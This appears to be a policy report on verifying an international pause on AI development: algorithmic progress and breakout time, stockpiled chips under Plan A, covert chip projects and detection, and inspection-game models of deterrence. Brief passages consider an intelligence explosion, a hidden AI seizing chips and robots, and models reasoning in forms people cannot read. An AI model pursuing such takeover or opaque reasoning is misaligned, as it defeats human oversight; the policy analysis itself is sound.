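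*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) also poses a serious challenge to METR's other finding, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. It points out that the leading edge of AI sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this view, each company got the same one-time boost at a different time, and AI assistance isn't needed to explain the speedup. Other work supports the argument about 2024. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration starting in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures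 and attributed it to reasoning models.

The Anthropic data are too sparse to settle the question. Another forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), replotted them and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic moved to a larger family of models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

The cause of any speed-up matters for an agreement. A backlog or a new training method shortens breakout time once, and negotiators can adjust the limits to allow for it. If AI is doing more of the research each year, breakout time falls faster each year, and a schedule for lowering the limits would be out of date soon after signing. The evidence so far doesn't rule out either cause.

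### Gains that appear only at large scale

The sixfold estimate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small run as on a large one. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded that the effect of scale was negligible. It estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

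Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave about an eightfold gain over a pre-2017 design. Adding other researchers' estimates for the untested improvements still kept the total below a hundredfold.

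Most of the missing gain seems to come from one change that helps more as runs get larger. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which soon replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale from about eightfold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of text added another 3.7-fold gain, again mainly at large scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at 10^22 operations. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might be only twentyfold, less than chips improved in a decade.

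As methods improve, a party that cheats needs an ever smaller run to reach the same forbidden capability, but the newest methods help less in smaller runs. The compute needed could therefore fall from 10^26 operations more slowly than sixfold a year, and the decline could keep slowing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case, in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. With methods at quality 1, a capability of 100 takes 100 units of compute. At quality 10, it takes 10 units. At quality 1,000, it still takes 10, because a run that small doesn't benefit from the better methods. If capability followed this formula, breakout time would fall for a while as methods improved, then stop falling.

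There is good reason to doubt that the real world is so reassuring. The same paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If an agreement froze compute, they would presumably look for methods that made better use of the compute they had.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is real but small. Companies probably measure progress from one year's model to the next, and compute doesn't grow enough in a year to inflate the figure much. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the gain looks 3.3-fold. On a run of the original size, the new methods give a 2.5-fold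 gain. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also have limits. Their models had at most 29 million weights, the figures for large runs are extrapolations, and they looked at no method later than 2023, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Their work is a good reason to plan with the upper rows of the table as well as the bottom one. But even if efficiency improves only two- or threefold a year, a 29-day run shrinks to a week or less in two years.

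### An agreement would slow the research too

All these rates come from years in which nobody limited AI research, so they may not hold under an agreement. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits would make some methods less useful and also harder to discover, because a method that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small experiment.

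Some proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty, would restrict research directly. Dean and Larsen's scheme would cut the share of a company's compute that goes to new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. If research slowed in proportion, a year's progress would take 3.3 years, and a sixfold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold. After two years, the 29-day run would take about ten days instead of 19 hours. Research may not slow that neatly, and AI that makes each experiment more productive could cancel some of the effect. Still, the trend is a poor reason to dismiss limits on research, since they are meant to slow it.

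So whether breakout time keeps shrinking depends partly on what the parties choose to allow. The premise that it does is most convincing for an agreement that limits the size of training runs but not research, because a company could then keep finding methods that it isn't allowed to use at full scale.

Pachocki has suggested that developers hold back from crossing agreed levels of pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues argue that unless the companies also limited their research, they would accumulate unused methods. If one company later broke the limit, or all of them relaxed it, progress could quickly return to near the original trend. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Almost every way of slowing AI leaves companies with something they could use later. If they move chips from capability research to other work, they can move them back, and if they have to wait before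 releasing models, they accumulate capable models.

They still favour such a limit, because a stock of unused methods does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, and the parties might lift the limit gradually or never. That is a fair defence of slowing down, but it does not help an inspector much, because anyone estimating breakout time has to assume that a party will use all its stored methods on the day it decides to cheat.

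### Chips that build up during a pause

A dispute over Plan A centres on stored capacity, meaning the chips and the known but unused techniques that build up under an agreement. Plan A is a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. From about 2030, it would pause most progress in AI software, just before AI could take over AI research, but let the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson calls the result "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

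The danger Davidson has in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, the improved systems do the next round faster, and so on, without waiting for new chips. The argument goes in steps:

1. Under Plan A, the compute stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold altogether.
2. It grows about another hundredfold by 2040, mostly at a slower pace.
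3. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. A hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that started in 2033 would go 5 × 5, or 25 times as fast. By 2040 there would have been four steps, and it would go about 600 times as fast.

An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

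The multiplication is right, but everything rests on the factor of five. Nobody has watched an intelligence explosion, so the factor is a guess, and in a chain of four steps a small change in it matters a lot:

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | A one-year explosion after 100 times the compute | After 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Threefold | 6 weeks | 4–5 days |
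| Twofold | 3 months | 23 days |

The shortest times are the least believable, because some steps in AI research have to wait for others to finish. But even in the twofold row, a year of warning would shrink to about three weeks by 2040, although every party had kept the agreement for a decade.

Unused techniques would make this worse. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A defector could read the list of banned methods and start using them all. Davidson says this would give it a big advantage almost instantly. That seems a little too quick for training methods, since the defector would still have to train a model with them. But if the banned methods amounted to two years of sixfold annual progress, the defector would get the entire 36-fold gain at once. The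 banned methods and the growing stock of chips also reinforce each other. If many methods work best at large scale, as the experiments suggest, banning them holds back more capability as chips accumulate.

There would also be more parties to worry about. Before the deal, the United States would have about 80 per cent of the relevant compute, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of a far larger stock, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. With the methods public, several more countries, and perhaps some companies, could attempt their own intelligence explosion.

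Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a party that fears a rival might finish in a week is tempted to go first. How much that instability matters also depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an unrestrained race would almost certainly have ended in disaster, little is lost if the deal breaks and a faster race follows. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, Plan A could create a new danger.

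### Why let the stock grow?

The AI Futures Project knows about this problem and has reasons for growing compute anyway. The main one is that extra compute can improve safety by letting developers use methods that are less efficient but easier to supervise. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read and check. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might do more with the same chips, but nobody could follow its reasoning. With plenty of compute, the parties could ban the opaque method and still get capable models, which could then help with AI safety research.

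If the parties want AI to improve slowly under supervision, it also seems safer for the improvement to come from more chips than from better methods. A better method can leak to a secret project in a single file or conversation, while a hundred thousand chips are hard to steal and fairly easy to watch. The plan addresses the stored chips by leaving each side able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down.

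Plan A treats published methods as fairly safe because only large, monitored clusters could use them. But Anthropic recently said that most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, the forum writer backslashN points out, a cluster too small for anyone to monitor closely might soon be enough. This objection gets stronger with every further gain in efficiency.

### Holding the chips fixed instead

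Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses Plan A, the parties would stop building AI chips and the factories that make them, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. They would have much less stored capacity, so the race would be slower if the deal broke down, and stopping along the way would be easier.

Forethought's essay acknowledges that with less compute to spare, developers might have to adopt the opaque kind of reasoning sooner, when they have weaker AI to help them make it safe. Better software would also leak. To limit this, Davidson suggests tightening security, preferring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software so closely around the legitimate projects' chips that it would run badly on anyone else's. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues would be reassuring here, since a small secret project would gain much less from a stolen method than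 the method's owners do.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If nobody could make the opaque models safe, the parties could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. Switching from chips to software would mean persuading governments to demolish data centres and factories worth enormous sums.

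This argument is strong on the politics of chips but underestimates the risk of software progress. Willing governments can dismantle a data centre and have inspectors confirm it is gone, but they cannot make researchers forget a method. If the parties allowed software progress first and more chips later, the new chips would run every method learned in the meantime, including any that had leaked. The parties would do better to hold chips fixed and also keep software research slow, which requires inspectors to check what researchers are doing as well as what machines they have.

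## Secret projects and hidden chips

The other side monitors a party's declared data centres with cameras and power meters. A party that wants to break an agreement could instead attempt a sneak-out through hidden facilities, as Iran might have done at Fordow if nobody had discovered the plant. Researchers call a hidden AI programme a covert project. It would have far fewer chips than an open breakout but possibly much more time, because the other side can't respond until it discovers the project.

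### How many chips a country could hide

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which made it for Plan A. It assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan's checks competently. On the median estimate, China could have hidden about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal began without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The forecasters think the United States could hide a similar share, but they have studied that case less closely.

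Turning the percentage into chips requires a world total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which puts the total at about 20 million. Half a per cent of that is 100,000, enough to do 10^26 operations in 29 days. But Plan A's deal would start around 2030, when the world would have many more chips. The forecasters' median for a hidden project at that point was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which at half a per cent implies a world total of about 300 million.

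| Share hidden | Chips hidden out of 20 million | Time for 10^26 operations | Chips hidden out of 300 million | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 145 days | 300,000 | 10 days |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 29 days | 1.5 million | 2 days |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 10 days | 4.2 million | 17 hours |

The times assume 40 per cent utilisation, which is optimistic for a secret project. Even so, the same percentage of unaccounted-for chips becomes a larger number as the world total grows. Inspectors who can account for 99.5 per cent of all chips could miss up to 100,000 today and 1.5 million in 2030. To keep the number down to 100,000 in 2030, they would have to account for 99.97 per cent.

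Growth in the chip stock after the deal starts matters less, as long as auditors control every chip factory from then on, because a covert project would keep the chips it had already hidden but get no more. Under Plan A, the world's stock would grow a hundredfold by 2033, to 30 billion H100-equivalents on these figures, and 1.5 million hidden chips would then be 0.005 per cent of the total. But if 0.5 per cent of the new chips were also diverted to covert projects, those projects would have 150 million. Governments that want an agreement therefore have good reason to sign it early, while there are fewer chips to track, and to have auditors in the factories from the first day.

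### Sales records and factory audits

The forecasters' estimate depends on several kinds of evidence, and sales records probably matter most. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Auditors tracking new chips would therefore have only a few plants to watch. For chips already sold, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of records from manufacturers and distributors. MIRI expects that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

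Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 per cent of the total, ten times the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden Chinese project. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see, so they could plausibly reduce that number tenfold, but none has tried. A chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI has found the buildings that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

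Smuggled chips are another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and the Chinese government may know where they are, but the United States doesn't. At the median estimate, a covert project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than a sixth of them.

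Trade records can expose chip smuggling, but slowly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI published this in September 2026, at least eight months after the last of those shipments. A covert project with 100,000 chips could have finished several 29-day training runs in that time.

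### Buildings, electricity and people

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. This suggests a detection threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, lower than the 50,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart suggested, but it rests on one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, though they think it would be difficult to hide one at the upper end.

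Electricity records help in a similar way. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There were between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. MIRI points out that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. But according to Scher and Thiergart, each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so a 10-megawatt site fitted with new chips in two years could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

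These methods all have gaps, which matter more as training takes less computing power, because a site small enough to escape notice can then do more. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of declared data centres or chip factories does. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of Plan A, warns in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that deals that have to work without trust become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

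A covert project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could reveal it even if satellites miss it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three largely independent layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. They rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. For example, if each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. A state that chose its staff for loyalty and threatened their families could lower these odds.

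MIRI is more confident about detection. Its draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to do 10^26 operations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the initial search for chips, inspections of suspicious sites, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers would together make a secret operation highly unlikely to escape detection. Combining methods does help, because a project has to escape all of them. But MIRI's confidence applies to a very strict regime, under which governments would have gathered nearly all the world's chips into monitored buildings.

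The figure of 0.5 per cent is therefore a forecast that depends on powers governments have not yet used. It seems reasonable if the United States and China both open their companies' sales records and let auditors into the chip plants. Without that access, the public evidence fits a figure several times higher.

### How far a hidden project would get

Some argue that covert projects would be too slow to matter. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Alexander similarly reports that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is near the top of the forecasters' range, and he says they calculated that a project with that share would need more than a decade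 to set off an intelligence explosion.

Some readers of Plan A found this hard to believe. The plan's pause begins in 2030, only about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human expert. Yet in the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project seems to need until about 2044. One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world would have had about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, so the project would have about a two-hundredth of the world's research compute. If progress fell in proportion to compute, the project would be about 200 times slower, but the forecast has it taking about 14 years to do one year's work, which is only a 14-fold slowdown.

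But 500,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in six days. Both figures can be right, because six days is the time for a known kind of training run, while fourteen years is the time to discover how to build something that nobody has built. The longer figure is therefore reassuring only if the agreement forbids something that still takes a lot of research. If it forbids a capability that existing models already have, or that post-training could add to them, a hidden project of this size might need only weeks.

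The opposing argument is that Plan A would make companies publish their research, so a covert project could read it and wouldn't have to do its own. The project would then avoid many of the experiments it lacks the chips to run. Critics also worry that the published methods could make existing open-weight models dangerous.

The AI Futures Project has considered three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, companies publish all their code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secret. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers see the secret work but live and work in long-term isolation, and pass on only the safety information that everyone has agreed to release. Algorithmic security keeps the same isolation but lets almost nothing out, perhaps a periodic signal that all is well or not. The first column of figures comes from the project's own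 analysis, and one of Plan A's authors estimated the rest:

| Level of openness | Progress in methods and data that leaks | Model weights that leak | All progress that covert projects can use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

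The published version labels the first column as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if it is the share that leaks. The totals are based on the assumption that half of all progress comes from methods and data, and half from training compute, which a covert project can benefit from only by stealing the weights of finished models. With total transparency, the total is half of 67 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or about 38 per cent. Even full publication doesn't leak everything, because some advances, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and software written for one kind of chip, are hard to copy from a paper.

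The even split is the weakest assumption, since Kaplan thinks better algorithms have dominated recent progress. If methods and data accounted for 80 per cent of it, total transparency would leak 56 per cent of all progress, and algorithmic security would leak 11 per cent. Plan A aims to change the split by getting most of the improvement from more chips, which would answer this objection as long as regulators can recognise a dangerous method before a company publishes it.

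Hidden projects gain from a pause even if nothing leaks. The agreement freezes the permitted frontier, so a project that is a year behind can catch up to a fixed level of capability. If it can also get new chips, it progresses faster every year. Gan finds that if compute keeps growing while everyone obeys a pause, a party that later starts advancing in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the capability gap has not shrunk.

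### Secret projects compared with a collapse of the deal

A covert project can win only if it stays hidden and progresses fast enough. The AI Futures Project gives a Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of doing both in its scenario, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. A reader of the project's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. China could sign the deal, run a hidden project and come out ahead even if the project failed, because American companies would have slowed down. A party may indeed have reasons to cheat other than outright victory, but the reader leaves out what China would lose if the project were exposed, which could include the deal that was slowing the Americans.

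One of Plan A's authors puts the risk from covert projects at around 20 per cent in the first ten years. The estimate is this high partly because it includes projects that are merely on course to overtake the deal and so force the other parties to react. The same author uses a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying over the same period. The author thinks a covert project would be about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown. Weighting the 20 per cent by that factor gives 26, so a breakdown is still almost twice as large a danger.

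These are personal judgements, and there is no record of AI agreements to check them against. The 50 per cent estimate looks fair given the history of nuclear agreements. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted for decades, until Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years before the United States left. If the yearly risk were constant, a 50 per cent risk over ten years would mean about 7 per cent a year and 75 per cent over twenty years. The 20 per cent risk from covert projects would rise to 36 per cent over the same twenty years. This growing risk is one reason Plan A's supporters want to finish the safety research within a decade or two instead of holding the pause indefinitely.

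The two risks also reinforce each other. Discovery of a hidden project is one of the most likely ways for a deal to end, and a government that expects the deal to end has more reason to start a hidden project as insurance. Suspicion alone could do the same damage, so being able to show that there is no secret project protects the deal.

If breakdown is the larger danger, the case for publishing research is stronger. Openness lets outside experts and each country's regulators check what the companies are doing, which makes disputes about compliance easier to settle. But after a breakdown, every party would have the published methods.

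### Destroying the chip factories

Davidson suggested that the parties stop building AI chips. Some critics of Plan A would go further to deal with both dangers, and have the United States, China and their allies destroy a large part of the existing chips, along with the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. A covert project would then have nowhere to get replacements, and its hidden stock would soon run down if, as one of these critics believes, most AI chips fail after about five years of use.

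The same critic thinks deterrence would be stronger too. Governments that had just demolished their own chip industries would plainly be serious, and would probably bomb any secret data centre they found. A hidden AI would also have fewer resources. Under Plan A it might seize part of an enormous stock of chips and robots, but without that stock it would have to build its own, which other countries would notice.

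One of Plan A's authors replied that each hidden chip would matter more if the agreement shrank the legal stock. A hundred thousand hidden chips are 0.03 per cent of a world stock of 300 million, but they would equal a tenth of the legal stock if only a million chips were left in legal use. The author imagines a secret project in 2040 that has spent a decade making its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient. In this scenario, negotiations over how to restart AI safely have dragged on, and the project is a few years from automating AI research, with no comparable legal project to stop it.

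Another participant in the discussion doubted that fear of AI would prevent cheating at all. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going slightly above it.

The reply about 2040 is less convincing if chips fail after five years, because few of the original 100,000 would still be working. But the five-year figure is a participant's impression, and chips might last longer with lighter use. The critics have a stronger argument about time. They estimate a more than 70 per cent chance that spies would uncover a hidden project. An 11 per cent chance of discovery each year would add up to about that over ten years, so a project that needs a decade would probably be discovered. But the same yearly chance comes to only about 1 per cent over a 29-day training run. Destroying the factories would therefore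 make long secret projects much harder, but would do little to stop one that already had enough chips and needed only a month.

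## A formal model of the shrinking response window

A government considering a hidden project has to weigh its chance of finishing unnoticed against what it would lose if caught, so even a moderate risk of discovery may deter it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator. Gan calculates how much monitoring would deter a secret advance during a pause, and how long two rival countries would consider that monitoring worthwhile.

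### Inspectors and cheats

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources decides how closely to check, and another party decides whether to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where a passenger without a ticket pays a fine only if an inspector checks. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in twenty makes dodging the fare cost as much, on average, as paying it.

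Avenhaus models a country's choice to comply with a treaty by giving compliance a payoff of zero, an undetected violation a gain of d, and a detected violation a loss of b. A country that cares only about its average payoff will comply if its chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d). If the loss from getting caught is twice the gain from escaping, inspectors need to catch only slightly more than a third of violations to deter it.

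Probably the first published inspection game, Dresher's in 1962, already dealt with inspections over time, as Avenhaus and Krieger recount in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020). Dresher suggested using it to verify a nuclear test ban. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) treated the timeliness of inspections together with deterrence. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) worked out when inspections deter a violation given a "critical time", the longest a violation can run before detection comes too late for the agreement to serve its purpose. Avenhaus and Krieger trace the critical time to the IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material. Inspectors win such a game if they detect the violation within the critical time and lose otherwise. Gan's response window plays the same role but shrinks while the agreement is in force.

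Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace this to a conflict between transparency and security. Access that convinces the other side may also help it plan an attack, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world was therefore never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count.

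Inspecting AI data centres could be just as awkward, since the same building may serve military customers and hold the weights of a country's best models.

### Four possible outcomes

Gan's game has a leader and a follower, which is six months behind. Both have agreed to pause research on new capabilities and continue research on safety, and each then chooses whether to comply or advance in secret. There are four possible outcomes for each country:

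| Outcome | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90 per cent if both countries pause, 80 per cent if one develops AI and 60 per cent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, they share control equally and each gets 2 instead. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

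Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 under an agreement that held. Of the extra 1.5, the lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 and the savings on development for 0.6.

Monitoring changes the choice because a violator may get caught. Gan measures the intensity of monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month once a country starts cheating. Findings come at random, so the chance of none within a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race value of 1.0. Otherwise, the violator gets 3.2.

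Restarting is a restorative measure, the kind that Iklé thought deterred only weakly. It can be enough to deter violations in this model because a violator that gets caught loses an agreement that is worth 1.5 more to the violator than a race.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Cheating does not pay if its average result is no better than the 2.5 from complying:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

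Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (the Greek letter xi), and it measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. The condition for deterrence is then

m ≥ ξ/w

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, and the chance of a finding within the window is only 32 per cent. Avenhaus's rule gives the same answer. A violator that escapes detection gains 0.7 compared with complying, and one that is caught loses 1.5, so a country complies as long as its chance of escaping is below 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent.

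This is encouraging for inspectors who have much less time, such as the 15 days in the earlier example. With Gan's payoffs, one unannounced visit every 39 days on average would be enough to deter a violation, provided that a visit always exposes a violation in progress. Monthly surprise visits would therefore be frequent enough, even though their 39 per cent chance of coming in time is well below the IAEA's 90 per cent standard. Quarterly visits, with a 15 per cent chance, would be too infrequent.

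Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than preventing one. If detection has a 32 per cent chance of coming in time, a government that attempts a breakout anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. It might try because it wants control more than its rival realises, or because it misjudges the odds. To keep the chance of success at or below β, the parties need m ≥ ln(1/β)/w. Keeping it to 10 per cent at the start of the pause takes 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

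The countries may not be willing to pay for the sixfold increase. In the main example, monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs, so the increase would cost each of them 5.2. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.056, or one finding every 18 months. At that intensity, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 per cent of the time.

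An agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed for deterrence is no more than both countries will pay for. This requires 0.383/w ≤ 0.056, so w must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

Enough monitoring makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to race, each still does best by racing.

### Running the clock

Catch-up time, the follower's counterpart to breakout time, is how long a secret programme would need to reach the leader's paused frontier. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

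The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose the leader has paused at 0 on the capability scale described earlier, where AI automates machine learning engineering, and the follower is a distance G below it. If the follower starts cheating d months into the pause, then t months later the gap is closing at a monthly rate of

0.1063 × G + 0.001616 × 2^((d + t)/12) × 10^(−G)

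The first term is copying, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The second is the follower's own research, which doubles in speed every year because compute doubles every six months and, by assumption, four times the compute gives only twice the research speed. The factor 10^(−G) reflects that weaker AI gives less help with research. The gap starts at 0.0585, and a spreadsheet is enough to calculate its decline in small time steps until it reaches zero.

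At the start of the pause, copying closes 0.0062 of the gap a month and the follower's own research closes 0.0014. Copying slows as there is less left to copy, so a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. A year later the gap and the rate of copying are the same, but the follower's own research would start at 0.0028 a month, and after two years at 0.0056. The catch-up time falls accordingly:

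| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An agreement worth 0.70 is worse than a race, which is worth 1.0. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months, even though both countries have complied throughout.

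A fixed deadline for detection would become outdated in the same way. Inspectors who can find a violation within ten months are early enough at the start of the pause, but for a violation that begins a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the ten-month deadline.

### Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring and the time needed to restart both change how long the agreement can last. The table gives the last month in which Gan's two countries would still support a planned 36-month pause:

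| Cost of monitoring | No restart delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (13.5) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main example (27) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double (54) | Never | Never | Never |

At double the cost, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. At half the cost and with no delay, the agreement lasts as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it.

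In the main example, the catch-up time falls by roughly a quarter of a month each month, so each extra month a country needs to respond shortens the agreement by about four months.

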